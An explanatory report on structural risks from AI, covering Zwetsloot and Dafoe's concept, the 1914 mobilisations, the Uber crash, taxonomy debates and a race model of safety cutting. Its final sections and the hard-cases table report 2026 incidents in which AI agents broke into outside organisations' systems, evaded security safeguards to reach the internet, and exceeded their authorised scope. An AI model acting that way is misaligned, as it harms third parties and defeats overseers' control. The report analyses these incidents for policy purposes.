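# Structural risks from AI: what they are and why evaluating them needs foresight

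## What is a structural risk from AI?

A structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a danger that arises mainly from incentives and interactions among many people, firms or states, rather than from one faulty system or one malicious person. It can lead to harm even when every AI system works as intended and no user means harm. For example, if a new technology gives a large advantage to the first company to adopt it, each company has a reason to cut its safety testing short, and a manager who insists on full testing may only lose customers to competitors.

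The idea of structural risk comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). The essay starts from the distinction between misuse and accident risks that most people in AI policy then used. Misuse risk is the risk that someone uses an AI system to do harm, such as by forging a video of a politician or sending out a drone that finds its own target. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. People who worry about misuse discuss who should have access to powerful tools and whether researchers should submit their work for review before publishing it. People who worry about accidents try to build systems whose workings a human can inspect and which do not fail badly in unfamiliar conditions.

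Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not reject this division, but they objected that both halves of it direct attention to the last step in the chain of causes, which is either a person misusing the technology or a system misbehaving. Policy then concentrates on that step too, with ethics guidelines for engineers, limits on plainly dangerous products and punishment for culprits. Often the chain is much longer, and somebody could have intervened far earlier. Some harms don't end in misuse or misbehavior at all. For example, AI that made nuclear arsenals easier to find could push a frightened government into a war fought without any AI.

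So they proposed adding a structural perspective, which means asking how the surrounding incentives and institutions cause or worsen any given risk. Later writers disagree over whether structural risk is a separate kind of risk or only a way of looking at every risk.

### Structure and agency

The term "structural" comes from the social sciences, where "structure" means the circumstances that shape people's choices, such as markets, laws, alliances and available technology. "Agency" means what particular people do within those circumstances.

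Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish structural risks from misuse and accidents by asking how much the risk would fall if one actor behaved differently. In a plain case of misuse, most of the danger goes away if the would-be attacker loses interest or never gets hold of the tool. In a plain accident, most of it goes away if a more patient or more competent engineer catches the fault. In a structural case, the risk stays roughly the same because somebody else faces the same pressures and does much the same thing.

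They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. A skier may have caused the slide to happen at that moment, but on a slope in that condition, the next skier or snowfall would probably have caused one anyway.

The test's result is a matter of degree and depends on how narrowly one describes the risk. The skier matters a great deal in explaining one avalanche on one afternoon, but hardly matters in explaining the avalanches on that slope over a whole winter.

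Whether a risk is structural also affects who can reduce it. If a change by one actor doesn't alter the risk, several actors have to change together, which usually takes a norm, a law or a treaty. Within a country, legislatures, courts and regulators can set common rules, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe say the biggest obstacle in practice is that regulators lack resources and competence. Countries have no authority above them to set such rules. Zwetsloot and Dafoe find some encouragement in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, but they add that such successes may hold only "for a while". They also want historians and social scientists to join the discussion, since many of them study how wars or segregation come about without anyone necessarily wanting them.

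### Two directions of influence

AI can change the environment in which people make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list questions an analyst can ask about any technology, which are whether it makes defensive preparations hard to tell from offensive ones, lets dangerous capabilities spread easily, adds to uncertainty, lets people benefit privately while harming the public, or makes a contest look winner-takes-all. In their economic examples, if AI favours size, big companies grow and markets drift towards monopoly. If it makes machines more attractive than workers, employers replace workers, and if it makes personal data cheap to collect and sell, privacy erodes. These harms can occur without anyone breaking a rule or writing a faulty program.

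The environment can also change how people build and use AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, on autonomous weapons. Work knew that such weapons carry a serious risk of accidents, and he thought the United States would adopt them only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating at machine speed. An accident with such a weapon would look like a technical failure, but the rivalry that led to the weapon's use would be part of the cause.

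For the first direction their main historical illustration is a century old and contains no AI. For the second it is a car crash.

### The railway timetables of 1914

In 1914 the large armies of continental Europe depended on conscription, with millions of trained men living as civilians until their government called them up. Mobilisation meant using trains to get each man to his unit, and then to get the units to the frontier with their guns, horses, fodder and field kitchens. According to the UK National Archives, France alone moved nearly 3 million men on 4,278 trains. General staffs had spent years perfecting the timetables, because they believed that whoever finished first would strike first and might win before the other side was ready. The plans left no room for improvisation, and of the great powers, only Russia had ever mobilised before.

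In late July 1914, after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Austria-Hungary mobilised against Serbia. Russia wanted to support Serbia and had planned to mobilise only part of its army, but it had learned from an earlier Balkan crisis that it could not do so, so it called up the whole army. Germany mobilised in response, and France followed at the start of August. Each government could describe its mobilisation as defence, but its rivals could see it as preparation for an attack. Waiting was dangerous because a country that mobilised after its neighbour might lose before its own army had assembled.

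On this reading, the railways contributed to the war by working well. They made speed decisive, and their interlocking schedules turned mobilisation into an all-or-nothing decision. A calmer minister in one country would still have faced a neighbour that could mobilise quickly.

Historians dispute how much of this is right. A. J. P. Taylor put the strong version, that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted in Derrick, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*). Gary Sheffield, in a commendation for Taylor's *War by Timetable*, says the thesis is still "hugely controversial". Stevenson (1999) phrased Taylor's title as a question, *War by timetable?*

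The evidence about Germany has also changed since Taylor wrote. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war, copies of German planning papers that scholars had believed lost in a 1945 air raid became available after the Soviet Union collapsed. Stig Förster's research showed that almost all of Germany's military leaders expected a long war. They still kept a plan designed for a quick victory over France, plausibly because it was the best one they had and because even a failed attack would capture valuable industry. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had altered the plan to spare the Netherlands, so that overseas goods could still reach Germany through neutral ports. The generals could revise the plan to suit their own expectations, so they were not fully bound by it. This counts against Taylor's word "imposed". It counts less against the weaker claim that Zwetsloot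 and Dafoe need, which is that the railways made caution riskier, and they acknowledge the debate.

### The Uber crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Two months later, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, released preliminary findings that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact, but that its automatic braking system was disabled (Fortune, 2018). Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system.

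Zwetsloot and Dafoe say engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit and had planned a test ride for April. Business Insider, citing newspaper reports, said Uber's cars had difficulty travelling 13 miles between interventions by the backup driver, while Waymo reported more than 5,500 miles and General Motors 1,200 in California in 2017. Career pressure and market competition would both have favoured a smoother ride over a safer one.

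The NTSB's full investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came out nine months after the essay and complicates this account. The car had two systems capable of emergency braking. One, fitted by the manufacturer, Volvo, shut off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies gave a technical reason for this, saying that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brake module could not resolve conflicting commands.

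Uber's own system could brake, but after recognising an emergency it waited one second in case the alarm was false or the human driver took over. It would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. In Tempe the software kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change erased the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It therefore recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the one-second wait left 0.2 seconds to brake.

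Uber told investigators that it added the pause because it was concerned about false alarms. That fits the account that engineers wanted a smooth ride, but it does not establish that they were thinking of competitors. The NTSB's statement of probable cause does not mention market pressure. It names the backup driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone, and lists Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

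Events after the crash may be better evidence for a structural reading than the reports about motives. Volvo simulated the collision with its own brake switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. By December 2018, when Uber resumed testing on public roads, it had moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's brake could stay on. It also phased out the one-second pause, and reported no increase in hard braking from false alarms. Uber had faced real technical obstacles, but it resolved the radar conflict within nine months once a death gave it a strong reason to.

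By the counterfactual test, a change in one person's behaviour makes most of the difference to this crash, but much less to crashes of this type. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would likely have avoided the crash or reduced its force. But the investigators also cite research from several fields which finds that people are very poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one about five months before the crash, so another driver would have had the same dull task and would also have been alone.

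An Uber manager had raised safety concerns with executives only days before the crash, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (*Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*, The Express Tribune).

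But competition did not determine every choice. Cruise, the self-driving affiliate of General Motors, worked in the same industry and used two people in each test car, according to Fortune (2019). However, General Motors was well ahead of Uber by the reported mileage figures, and a leading company can probably afford a second salary more easily than one whose project may be about to close. It is hard to tell how much of the difference came from competitive pressure and how much from management.

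### Basic terms

Writers on structural risk borrow a few terms from economics, systems analysis and planning. One is "incentive", which means anything that makes one option better or worse than another for the person choosing. A shop assistant who works on commission has an incentive to recommend the more expensive kettle.

Incentives that are harmless on their own can together produce a collective action problem, where each actor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had coordinated. For example, when the front rows at a concert stand to see better, everyone behind them has to stand too, and the whole audience ends up with sore feet and the same view as before.

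In a reinforcing loop, a change has effects that feed back and enlarge it, as when guests at a party raise their voices to be heard over other guests who have raised theirs. The mobilisations of 1914 were a reinforcing loop. In a balancing loop, the effects counteract the original change, as when a thermostat turns the heating off once the room is warm. Regulation can act as a balancing loop, though sometimes it comes late. Arizona's governor ordered Uber to stop its tests in the state eight days after Herzberg's death.

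Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard or impossible to reverse. For example, a country that drives on the left can switch to the right only if it changes its junctions, road signs and drivers' habits at about the same time.

Foresight means exploring several possible futures in a structured way to prepare for them. A couple planning an outdoor wedding use foresight when they work out what to do if it rains, the caterer cancels or twenty extra guests turn up. They can do this without knowing how likely any of these events is. Forecasting means assigning probabilities to defined events so that someone can check them later. For example, a weather service might forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain for Saturday, and anyone can later count how often it rained on the days given that figure.

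## Is structural risk a separate kind of risk or a way of looking at every risk?

The essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe that introduced structural risk supports both answers. They called structure a perspective, which makes it a way of looking at any risk. But in their summary they also mention "other kinds of risk", such as AI's effects on nuclear deterrence, that do not fit neatly under misuse or accident. That makes structural risk sound like a separate kind, and some later writers have used it that way. For example, *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper, cites the essay and lists accident, misuse and structural risks side by side.

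A funder can work out how much of the danger from AI is structural, and spend accordingly, only if structural risk is a separate kind of risk. If it is a way of looking at every risk, the same risk can be both structural and accidental, so the funder can't divide the danger between the two.

### The case for a perspective

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argue that structure is primarily a perspective on risk. They were confused about where the category ended, because many accidents have structural causes, such as a developer's incentive to skimp on safety. They became less confused once they stopped looking for a boundary. Since anyone can analyse any risk this way, they concluded that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the risk of an AI catastrophe is structural.

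Suppose a city has ten robot-taxi crashes in a year, and an inquiry finds that easing commercial deadlines would have prevented six of them and better engineering would have prevented seven. Since six and seven add up to thirteen, at least three crashes depended on both deadline pressure and an engineering fault. Nobody can divide the ten crashes into a structural share and an accidental share without counting those crashes twice or assigning them arbitrarily.

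Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking how important structural causes are for a particular risk, and how much changing incentives would reduce that risk compared with other measures. The inquiry in the example could answer both questions.

They still find it useful to separate two groups of risks, which correspond to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two directions of influence. The first is AI risks with structural causes. For example, a research team might release a language model because publication brings prestige, and strangers might then use the model to mass-produce misinformation. The second is non-AI risks partly caused by AI, where the final harm need not involve AI. For example, AI might speed up biotechnology research, and an attacker might later use the results.

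Both examples involve someone with bad intentions, so they are also cases of misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone accept this overlap, and they also accept that some risks, such as the drift towards monopoly, are neither accidents nor misuse. In a footnote, they allow that someone could define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, provided that the writer says so and admits that the boundary is vague. The two readings are therefore closer than they first appear, since some risks can be identified only from the structural perspective, but they have no clear boundary.

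Clarke later became more sceptical, writing in a comment under the post that the concept mostly "just introduces unnecessary/confusing abstraction". He said that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, so people should keep all three in mind. One could call a risk structural when it is mostly about incentives, but he found it unclear what "mostly" means.

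Clarke's list is easier to use than the original concept, but it leaves out Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test, which is whether the risk would fall if one actor behaved differently. Incompetence can be structural by that test. If every company in an industry hires poorly trained operators because they are cheap, replacing the operators at one company does little to make the industry safer.

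### What the word "accident" conveys

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Krueger (2023) attacked the division between accident and misuse that structural risk was meant to supplement. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, as he would with any technology that can do a lot of harm to outsiders. He argues that calling a resulting disaster an "accident" makes it sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known better. In the discussion under his post, he added that a known side effect is not an accident. He also objects to "misuse" because it suggests a villain who wanted the disaster. He thinks almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk of it for a large personal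 benefit.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that he had the opposite impression of the words. To him, "accident" seemed to invite blame when a company had released a product. For example, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. "Structural" sounded to him as though no particular person or organisation had done anything wrong. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" often describes reality better. He worried that without the term, people would tell developers to be more careful and overlook their incentives to be less careful.

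Fields use the word "accident" differently, so it's hard to say that either of them is right. Others in the discussion said that aviation specialists use it for any unplanned and undesired loss, while road safety specialists are giving it up because it suggests that nobody is to blame. In AI, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, which leaves open whether anyone is to blame. Krueger thought this was probably a useful simplification for its purpose.

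But at least one later survey supports his worry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as failures that happen despite developers' good intentions and reasonable safety practices. It gives the space shuttle Challenger disaster as an example of well-intentioned failure. Yet Shah and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, cite Challenger as a case where upper management did not take concerns from lower levels seriously enough. The survey's definition fits Challenger poorly because it assumes reasonable safety practices.

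Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, defended the distinction behind the words. He argued that an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on is a different problem from one that does what they wanted, and he finds that newcomers tend to assume the latter. Rob Bensinger objected to replacing "accident" with "recklessness" because machine learning researchers who don't feel reckless might conclude that the warning was about somebody else.

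Byrnes has a point, since a developer who fears misuse will restrict access to a system, while one who fears unintended behaviour will change how the system is trained and tested. However, two words leave nothing for the wide middle ground that Krueger describes. The discussion under Clarke and Whittlestone's post contains a finer scale, taken from law:

- Intent, where someone wants the harm.
- Oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect of something else they want.
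- Recklessness, where they know there is a chance of harm.
- Negligence, where they should have known.
- Accident, where nobody could have expected them to know.

Krueger's careless companies belong somewhere in the middle three.

This scale concerns what an actor knew and wanted, which the counterfactual test doesn't cover, and the two can vary independently. A manager who knowingly releases an unsafe product because all the competitors do so is reckless, and the risk is also structural. The manager still deserves blame, although dismissing them may do little to make the next product safer. This answers most of Shah's objection. It also means that "structural" doesn't belong in a list with "accident" and "misuse", because only those two words describe intent.

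### Kilian's classes and drivers

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to map structural risks. It defines them as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within the broader social and technical system, including chains of events that feed back on one another, incentive structures and imbalances of power. Analysts can use this definition to decide where to look, but it excludes very little, and Kilian acknowledges that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. He introduces structural risk as a distinct category but later writes that it may be clearer as a perspective.

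He adds a third class to Clarke and Whittlestone's two:

- **Antecedent structural causes** are social conditions that come before a hazard from AI. His example is the norm among software developers of publishing their work openly. If a developer publishes a powerful model in full, others can strip out its safety measures, and a government might build the model into its defences without knowing about a critical flaw.
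- **Antecedent AI system causes** start with the technology. Kilian's example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which he says many believe have pushed users towards more extreme content and contributed to political polarisation.
- **Deleterious feedback loops** are reinforcing loops that do damage. In his example, mistrust of China led the United States to restrict exports of advanced chips, which sped up China's efforts to make its own and created a black market.

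Kilian admits that sorting risks in this way is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem", because events in one class set off events in the others. He also says that all structural risks involve feedback loops, so his third class is a matter of emphasis. In the chip dispute, an analyst who begins with mistrust between the two governments will find a structural cause, while one who begins with the military usefulness of AI will find a technological one. Analysts can use the classes to trace a chain of causes, but they can't assign each risk to just one class.

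Kilian sees trust, power and incentives as the drivers behind all three classes. For example, a government that does not trust its rival to show restraint has an incentive to put untested AI into its own strategic defences. Doing so may shift the balance of power and give the rival new reasons for distrust. Kilian traces these drivers at every level, from individuals to the whole world.

Clarke and Whittlestone count only incentives as structural factors, so Kilian's list of drivers is considerably broader. The broader list helps with cases such as disinformation, where people may stop trusting accurate news even though nobody's incentives for publishing it have changed. But Kilian also counts the opposite of each driver, such as distrust or the loss of power, and it's hard to think of a social change that involves none of these drivers or their opposites.

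Shah and colleagues define structural risks much more narrowly, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes extend over a long enough period that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. This long period separates structural risks from what they call mistakes, in which an AI system unknowingly does harm through a short sequence of outputs. They argue that misuse, misalignment (an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent), mistakes and structural risks call for different remedies. They also say that these four areas overlap and don't cover everything.

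Both conditions in this definition create problems. The condition about intent excludes misinformation that people spread on purpose, even if AI has given many more people a reason to spread it. The condition about time is hard to apply to events such as a market crash that takes minutes but may depend on trading arrangements that firms and exchanges built up over years.

### Systemic risk and multi-agent risk

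People sometimes use "systemic" to mean "structural". In its general sense, a systemic risk is the risk of harm spreading through a connected system, as when one bank's failure brings down the banks that lent to it. One incompetent banker can start such a failure, so a systemic risk need not come from the incentives of many actors. Conversely, a risk could be structural without being systemic if employers each replaced workers with machines for the same reason but no failure spread between them.

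*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, published online by the European Commission, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. These capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to such things as public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of businesses that build on the models.

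The EU's definition of systemic risk does not mention incentives or the number of actors. It could cover the risk from one extremist using a leading model to design a weapon, but not the risk from a ruinous contest between companies using simple, specialised AI.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. They note that the EU uses the term differently. The 2025 edition described systemic risks as broader societal risks "beyond the capabilities of individual models", which is close to the opposite of the EU's definition.

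The 2026 edition's chapter on systemic risks covers only labour markets and human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Bengio and colleagues discuss competition between developers in another chapter, as an obstacle to managing risks. They say it may force companies to choose between releasing products faster and investing in reducing risk. They treat competition much as Clarke and Whittlestone recommend, as something that can worsen any risk.

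Multi-agent risk is different again. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) study what can go wrong when several AI agents (AI systems that can act with limited human oversight) interact. They distinguish miscoordination, in which agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, from conflict and from collusion, in which agents cooperate at somebody else's expense. They also list seven risk factors, including selection pressures and network effects, and observe that earlier work on competitive pressure dealt mainly with firms and states.

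Multi-agent and structural risks can occur together or separately. Hammond and colleagues include a case study of algorithmic collusion in the German petrol market, where both the sellers' interest in higher prices and the behaviour of their software matter. But if two warehouse robots keep blocking each other, the problem is multi-agent and not structural, because their owner can reprogram both.

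### Five hard cases

The table applies these definitions to five cases. In one, disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, AI agents under test broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. Clarke and Whittlestone discuss the Uber crash, misinformation and fossil fuels, but most of the entries are this report's application of the definitions rather than their verdicts.

| Case | Accident or misuse? | Where incentives may enter | Kilian's class | Systemic: EU | Systemic: Bengio and colleagues | Multi-agent? |
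|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash, 2018 | Accident, with some negligence | Pressure for a smooth ride | Antecedent structural cause | No | No | No |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Accident in the broad sense | Rewards for fast trading | Feedback loop | No | No | Yes, if trading programs count as agents |
| Climate change | Neither | Users of fuel benefit while everyone bears the harm | None, except where AI adds to it | No | No | No |
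| AI-made disinformation campaign | Misuse | Cheap content makes campaigns worthwhile | Antecedent AI system cause, then a feedback loop | Possibly | No, malicious use | Only if agents interact |
| Intrusions by test agents, 2026 | Accident, perhaps with negligence | Possible pressure to test quickly | Antecedent structural cause, if such pressure contributed | Possibly | No, a malfunction | Where agents acted together |

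Climate change passes the counterfactual test more clearly than any of the AI cases, since the climate would hardly change if one driver stopped driving. Clarke and Whittlestone use fossil fuels as an example of harm without malice or malfunction. On the legal scale, though, a driver who knows about global warming causes harm as a known side effect. So harm can be structural even when most of the people involved know about it.

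As with the avalanche, the result for disinformation depends on how narrowly one describes the risk. One campaign may end if its organiser gives up. But the number of campaigns in the following year probably depends much more on how much they cost and what they achieve, so other organisers would replace most of the campaigns lost when one gives up.

The intrusions are harder to judge because what matters is why the agents could reach outside systems at all. One explanation, proposed in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), is that AI organisations may drift towards failure without negligence or malice. The paper argues that a company can complete every safety process and still drift, because the drift happens through those processes. If that's right, a laboratory would probably still drift under new managers, and the intrusions would have a structural cause even without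 competition between laboratories.

However, the paper's argument is based on a pattern found in three earlier technological disasters. That pattern is a reason to look for drift at AI companies, but it isn't evidence that drift caused these intrusions. Haste or an ordinary configuration error could have produced the same result. It happened at two competing companies, which suggests a common cause, but that cause could be their shared technology as easily as their market.

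### Setting priorities without a sharp boundary

Some arguments about priorities need clear limits on what counts as structural risk. *What we're missing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that structural risks deserve more attention because they would remain even if developers made AI safe and people used it responsibly. Whether the field neglects these risks depends heavily on which work counts as addressing them. If a law requiring every developer to test its models counts, a good deal of AI policy is already about structural risk. The field is much smaller if it includes only research on matters such as monopoly and nuclear deterrence. Anyone who claims neglect should therefore list the activities they are counting.

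The vague boundary matters less when the choice is between particular measures. In the robot-taxi example, the city can compare the cost of easing deadlines with the cost of better engineering, but it has to allow for the overlap between them. Easing deadlines would prevent six of the ten crashes on its own, but at most three more once better engineering has prevented seven. Because the value of a structural measure depends on which other measures are already in place, a fixed budget share for "structural risk" would be hard to justify.

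A rough category can still help to divide up work. Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their research plan because a single technical solution is unlikely and deciding what would count as a solution may require a broader political discussion. That is reasonable for a technical plan. But they warn that if one developer prevents misuse and others don't, an attacker can switch to a less secure system. So other developers' incentives affect whether the plan for misuse works, even though the plan leaves out structural risks.

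Safety engineering can help set priorities without settling whether structural risk is a separate kind of risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, distinguishes accidents from hazards, which are conditions in a system that could lead to harm but have not yet done so. The paper recommends designing hazards out of a system where possible, rather than trying to control them afterwards. A release date that leaves no time for testing is a hazard, whether the eventual harm comes from a malfunction or from a criminal who finds a weakness that testing would have revealed.

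## How can competition push careful developers into taking risks?

Race dynamics are a form of competition in which each developer or state gives up some safety to avoid falling behind. When a company leaves no time for testing before a release, it has often set the date in response to a competitor. Suppose two companies are building similar AI systems, and each plans six months of safety testing. One company's managers realise that if they stop after five months, they will release first and win most of the customers. Five months seems nearly as good as six, so they cut a month. The other company must then either lose the customers or cut its own testing to four months. After a few rounds, both companies do little testing, and neither is further ahead than when both planned six months.

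Every manager here could defend each cut to a board. But the cuts reinforce each other, and the companies face a collective action problem, since both would prefer the six months they started with. *The AI Risk Spectrum* classes race dynamics as a "risk amplifier" rather than a separate risk, because pressure to deploy early makes every other category of risk more likely and more severe.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to examine how far competing developers will cut safety precautions before one of them stops.

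### The race model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.7 gains 0.3 on its rivals and takes on a 30 per cent chance of disaster if it wins.

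A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is the enmity between teams. When e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Every team in this model would most like to win with full safety, because a winner's expected payoff equals its safety level, s.

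Now suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage over the runner-up D. If both teams begin at full safety, the leader is going to win. But the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its safety by slightly more than D, after which the leader has to make a cut of its own, and so on. Armstrong and colleagues find that this stops when the leader's safety has fallen to

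s = min(1, D/e)

which means D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1. They give only a brief reason, which is that at this point the runner-up would gain too little from winning to justify the extra risk. The algebra behind it is short. If the runner-up lets a leader with safety s win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, so its expected payoff is s(1 − e). To win, it must cut its own safety to just below s − D, and its expected payoff is then also just below s − D. It therefore holds back if

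s(1 − e) ≥ s − D

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without being overtaken, so it settles at that limit.

If the lead D is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 0.6. The runner-up then expects 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from letting the leader win, and slightly less than 0.2 from overtaking it. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the runner-up would expect 0.3 from holding back and nearly 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. If e falls to 0.25, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.8 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster drops to 0.2. Doubling the lead to 0.4 with e at 0.5 has the same effect.

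### What if the leader refuses to race?

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a leader that commits to full safety whatever its rivals do, but the outcome follows from their assumptions. With D = 0.2, e = 0.5 and only two teams, the runner-up cuts its safety to just under 0.8 and wins. The chance of disaster is then about 0.2, compared with 0.6 when both teams race. The leader loses nothing by committing, because its expected payoff is 0.4 either way.

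However, the leader would have to be unable to go back on its promise. Once the runner-up has cut its safety to just under 0.8, the leader could still win by cutting its own to just under 1, which would more than double its expected payoff, so a rival that foresees this has no reason to believe the promise.

A third team can also make the leader's restraint harmful. Suppose the third team is only 0.05 behind the runner-up. With the leader out of contention, these two race each other, and the winner has a safety level of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The chance of disaster is then 0.9, which is higher than if the careful leader had raced. In this model, one developer's restraint can greatly reduce or increase the risk, depending on how close its rivals are to each other.

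### More information and more teams

Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows everyone's. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability matters much more than corner-cutting.

Surprisingly, the risk of disaster is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give no chance of disaster in that case, a chance of one in three when each team knows only its own capability, and about 0.42 when all capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low, but such a team seldom wins. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. Public knowledge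 can be safer than private knowledge if enmity and µ are both low. At e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 0.67 with public knowledge and 0.78 with private.

The number of teams doesn't appear in the formula D/e, but it affects the likely size of the lead, D. With µ = 1, the average lead is 0.33 for two teams and 0.17 for five. At e = 1 and with public knowledge, this raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 per cent. Extra teams also increase the danger when teams have no information. With private knowledge and a high µ, however, extra teams reduce the danger because they make a weak, risk-taking team less likely to win. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

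Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and steering research towards methods where skimping on safety brings little advantage. They are more cautious about recommending secrecy because it can undermine trust.

### Which assumptions carry the result?

The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *ai race* gives two conditions for applying the model to a technology. The first team to develop the technology must get a disproportionate share of the benefits, and teams must be able to speed up by relaxing their precautions.

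If finishing second is still profitable, enmity (e) is low. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can choose full safety as long as e is 0.2 or less. So a market in which several companies can do well is much less dangerous than one in which the winner takes nearly everything.

The condition about precautions holds for only some kinds of safety work. A coding assistant that deletes its customers' files will sell badly, so its maker has a commercial reason to fix it whether or not it is in a race. The model fits better when a precaution takes time and customers would not notice if it were skipped, as with a test for a rare catastrophic failure.

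The model also leaves out regulators, binding agreements and warnings. Teams choose their safety levels once, and the result is either a success or a disaster. Real developers have smaller accidents first and sometimes change their practices in response, as Uber did after the Tempe crash.

Nobody has measured e for real companies, so the 0.6 in the example is not an estimate. The direction of each effect is more useful than the numbers. Close competitors, high stakes and mistrust should all lower safety, even among people who would rather be careful.

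### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that ties the development of more capable models to safeguards. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause if the safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

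This is close to the formula, which implies more caution when D is large and less when D is small. The old pledge resembled the binding promise discussed above, and what happened to it suggests that such a promise is hard to keep when the company that made it can also withdraw it. Anthropic could answer that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones continue without it, as in the three-team case.

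But developers also slowed down on their own that year. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic, which had disclosed intrusions by its own models, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

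In September, an internal OpenAI model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models, which the company said hurt it competitively. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

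These pauses are evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition. They are weaker evidence that companies will be careful in advance, because each pause followed an incident.

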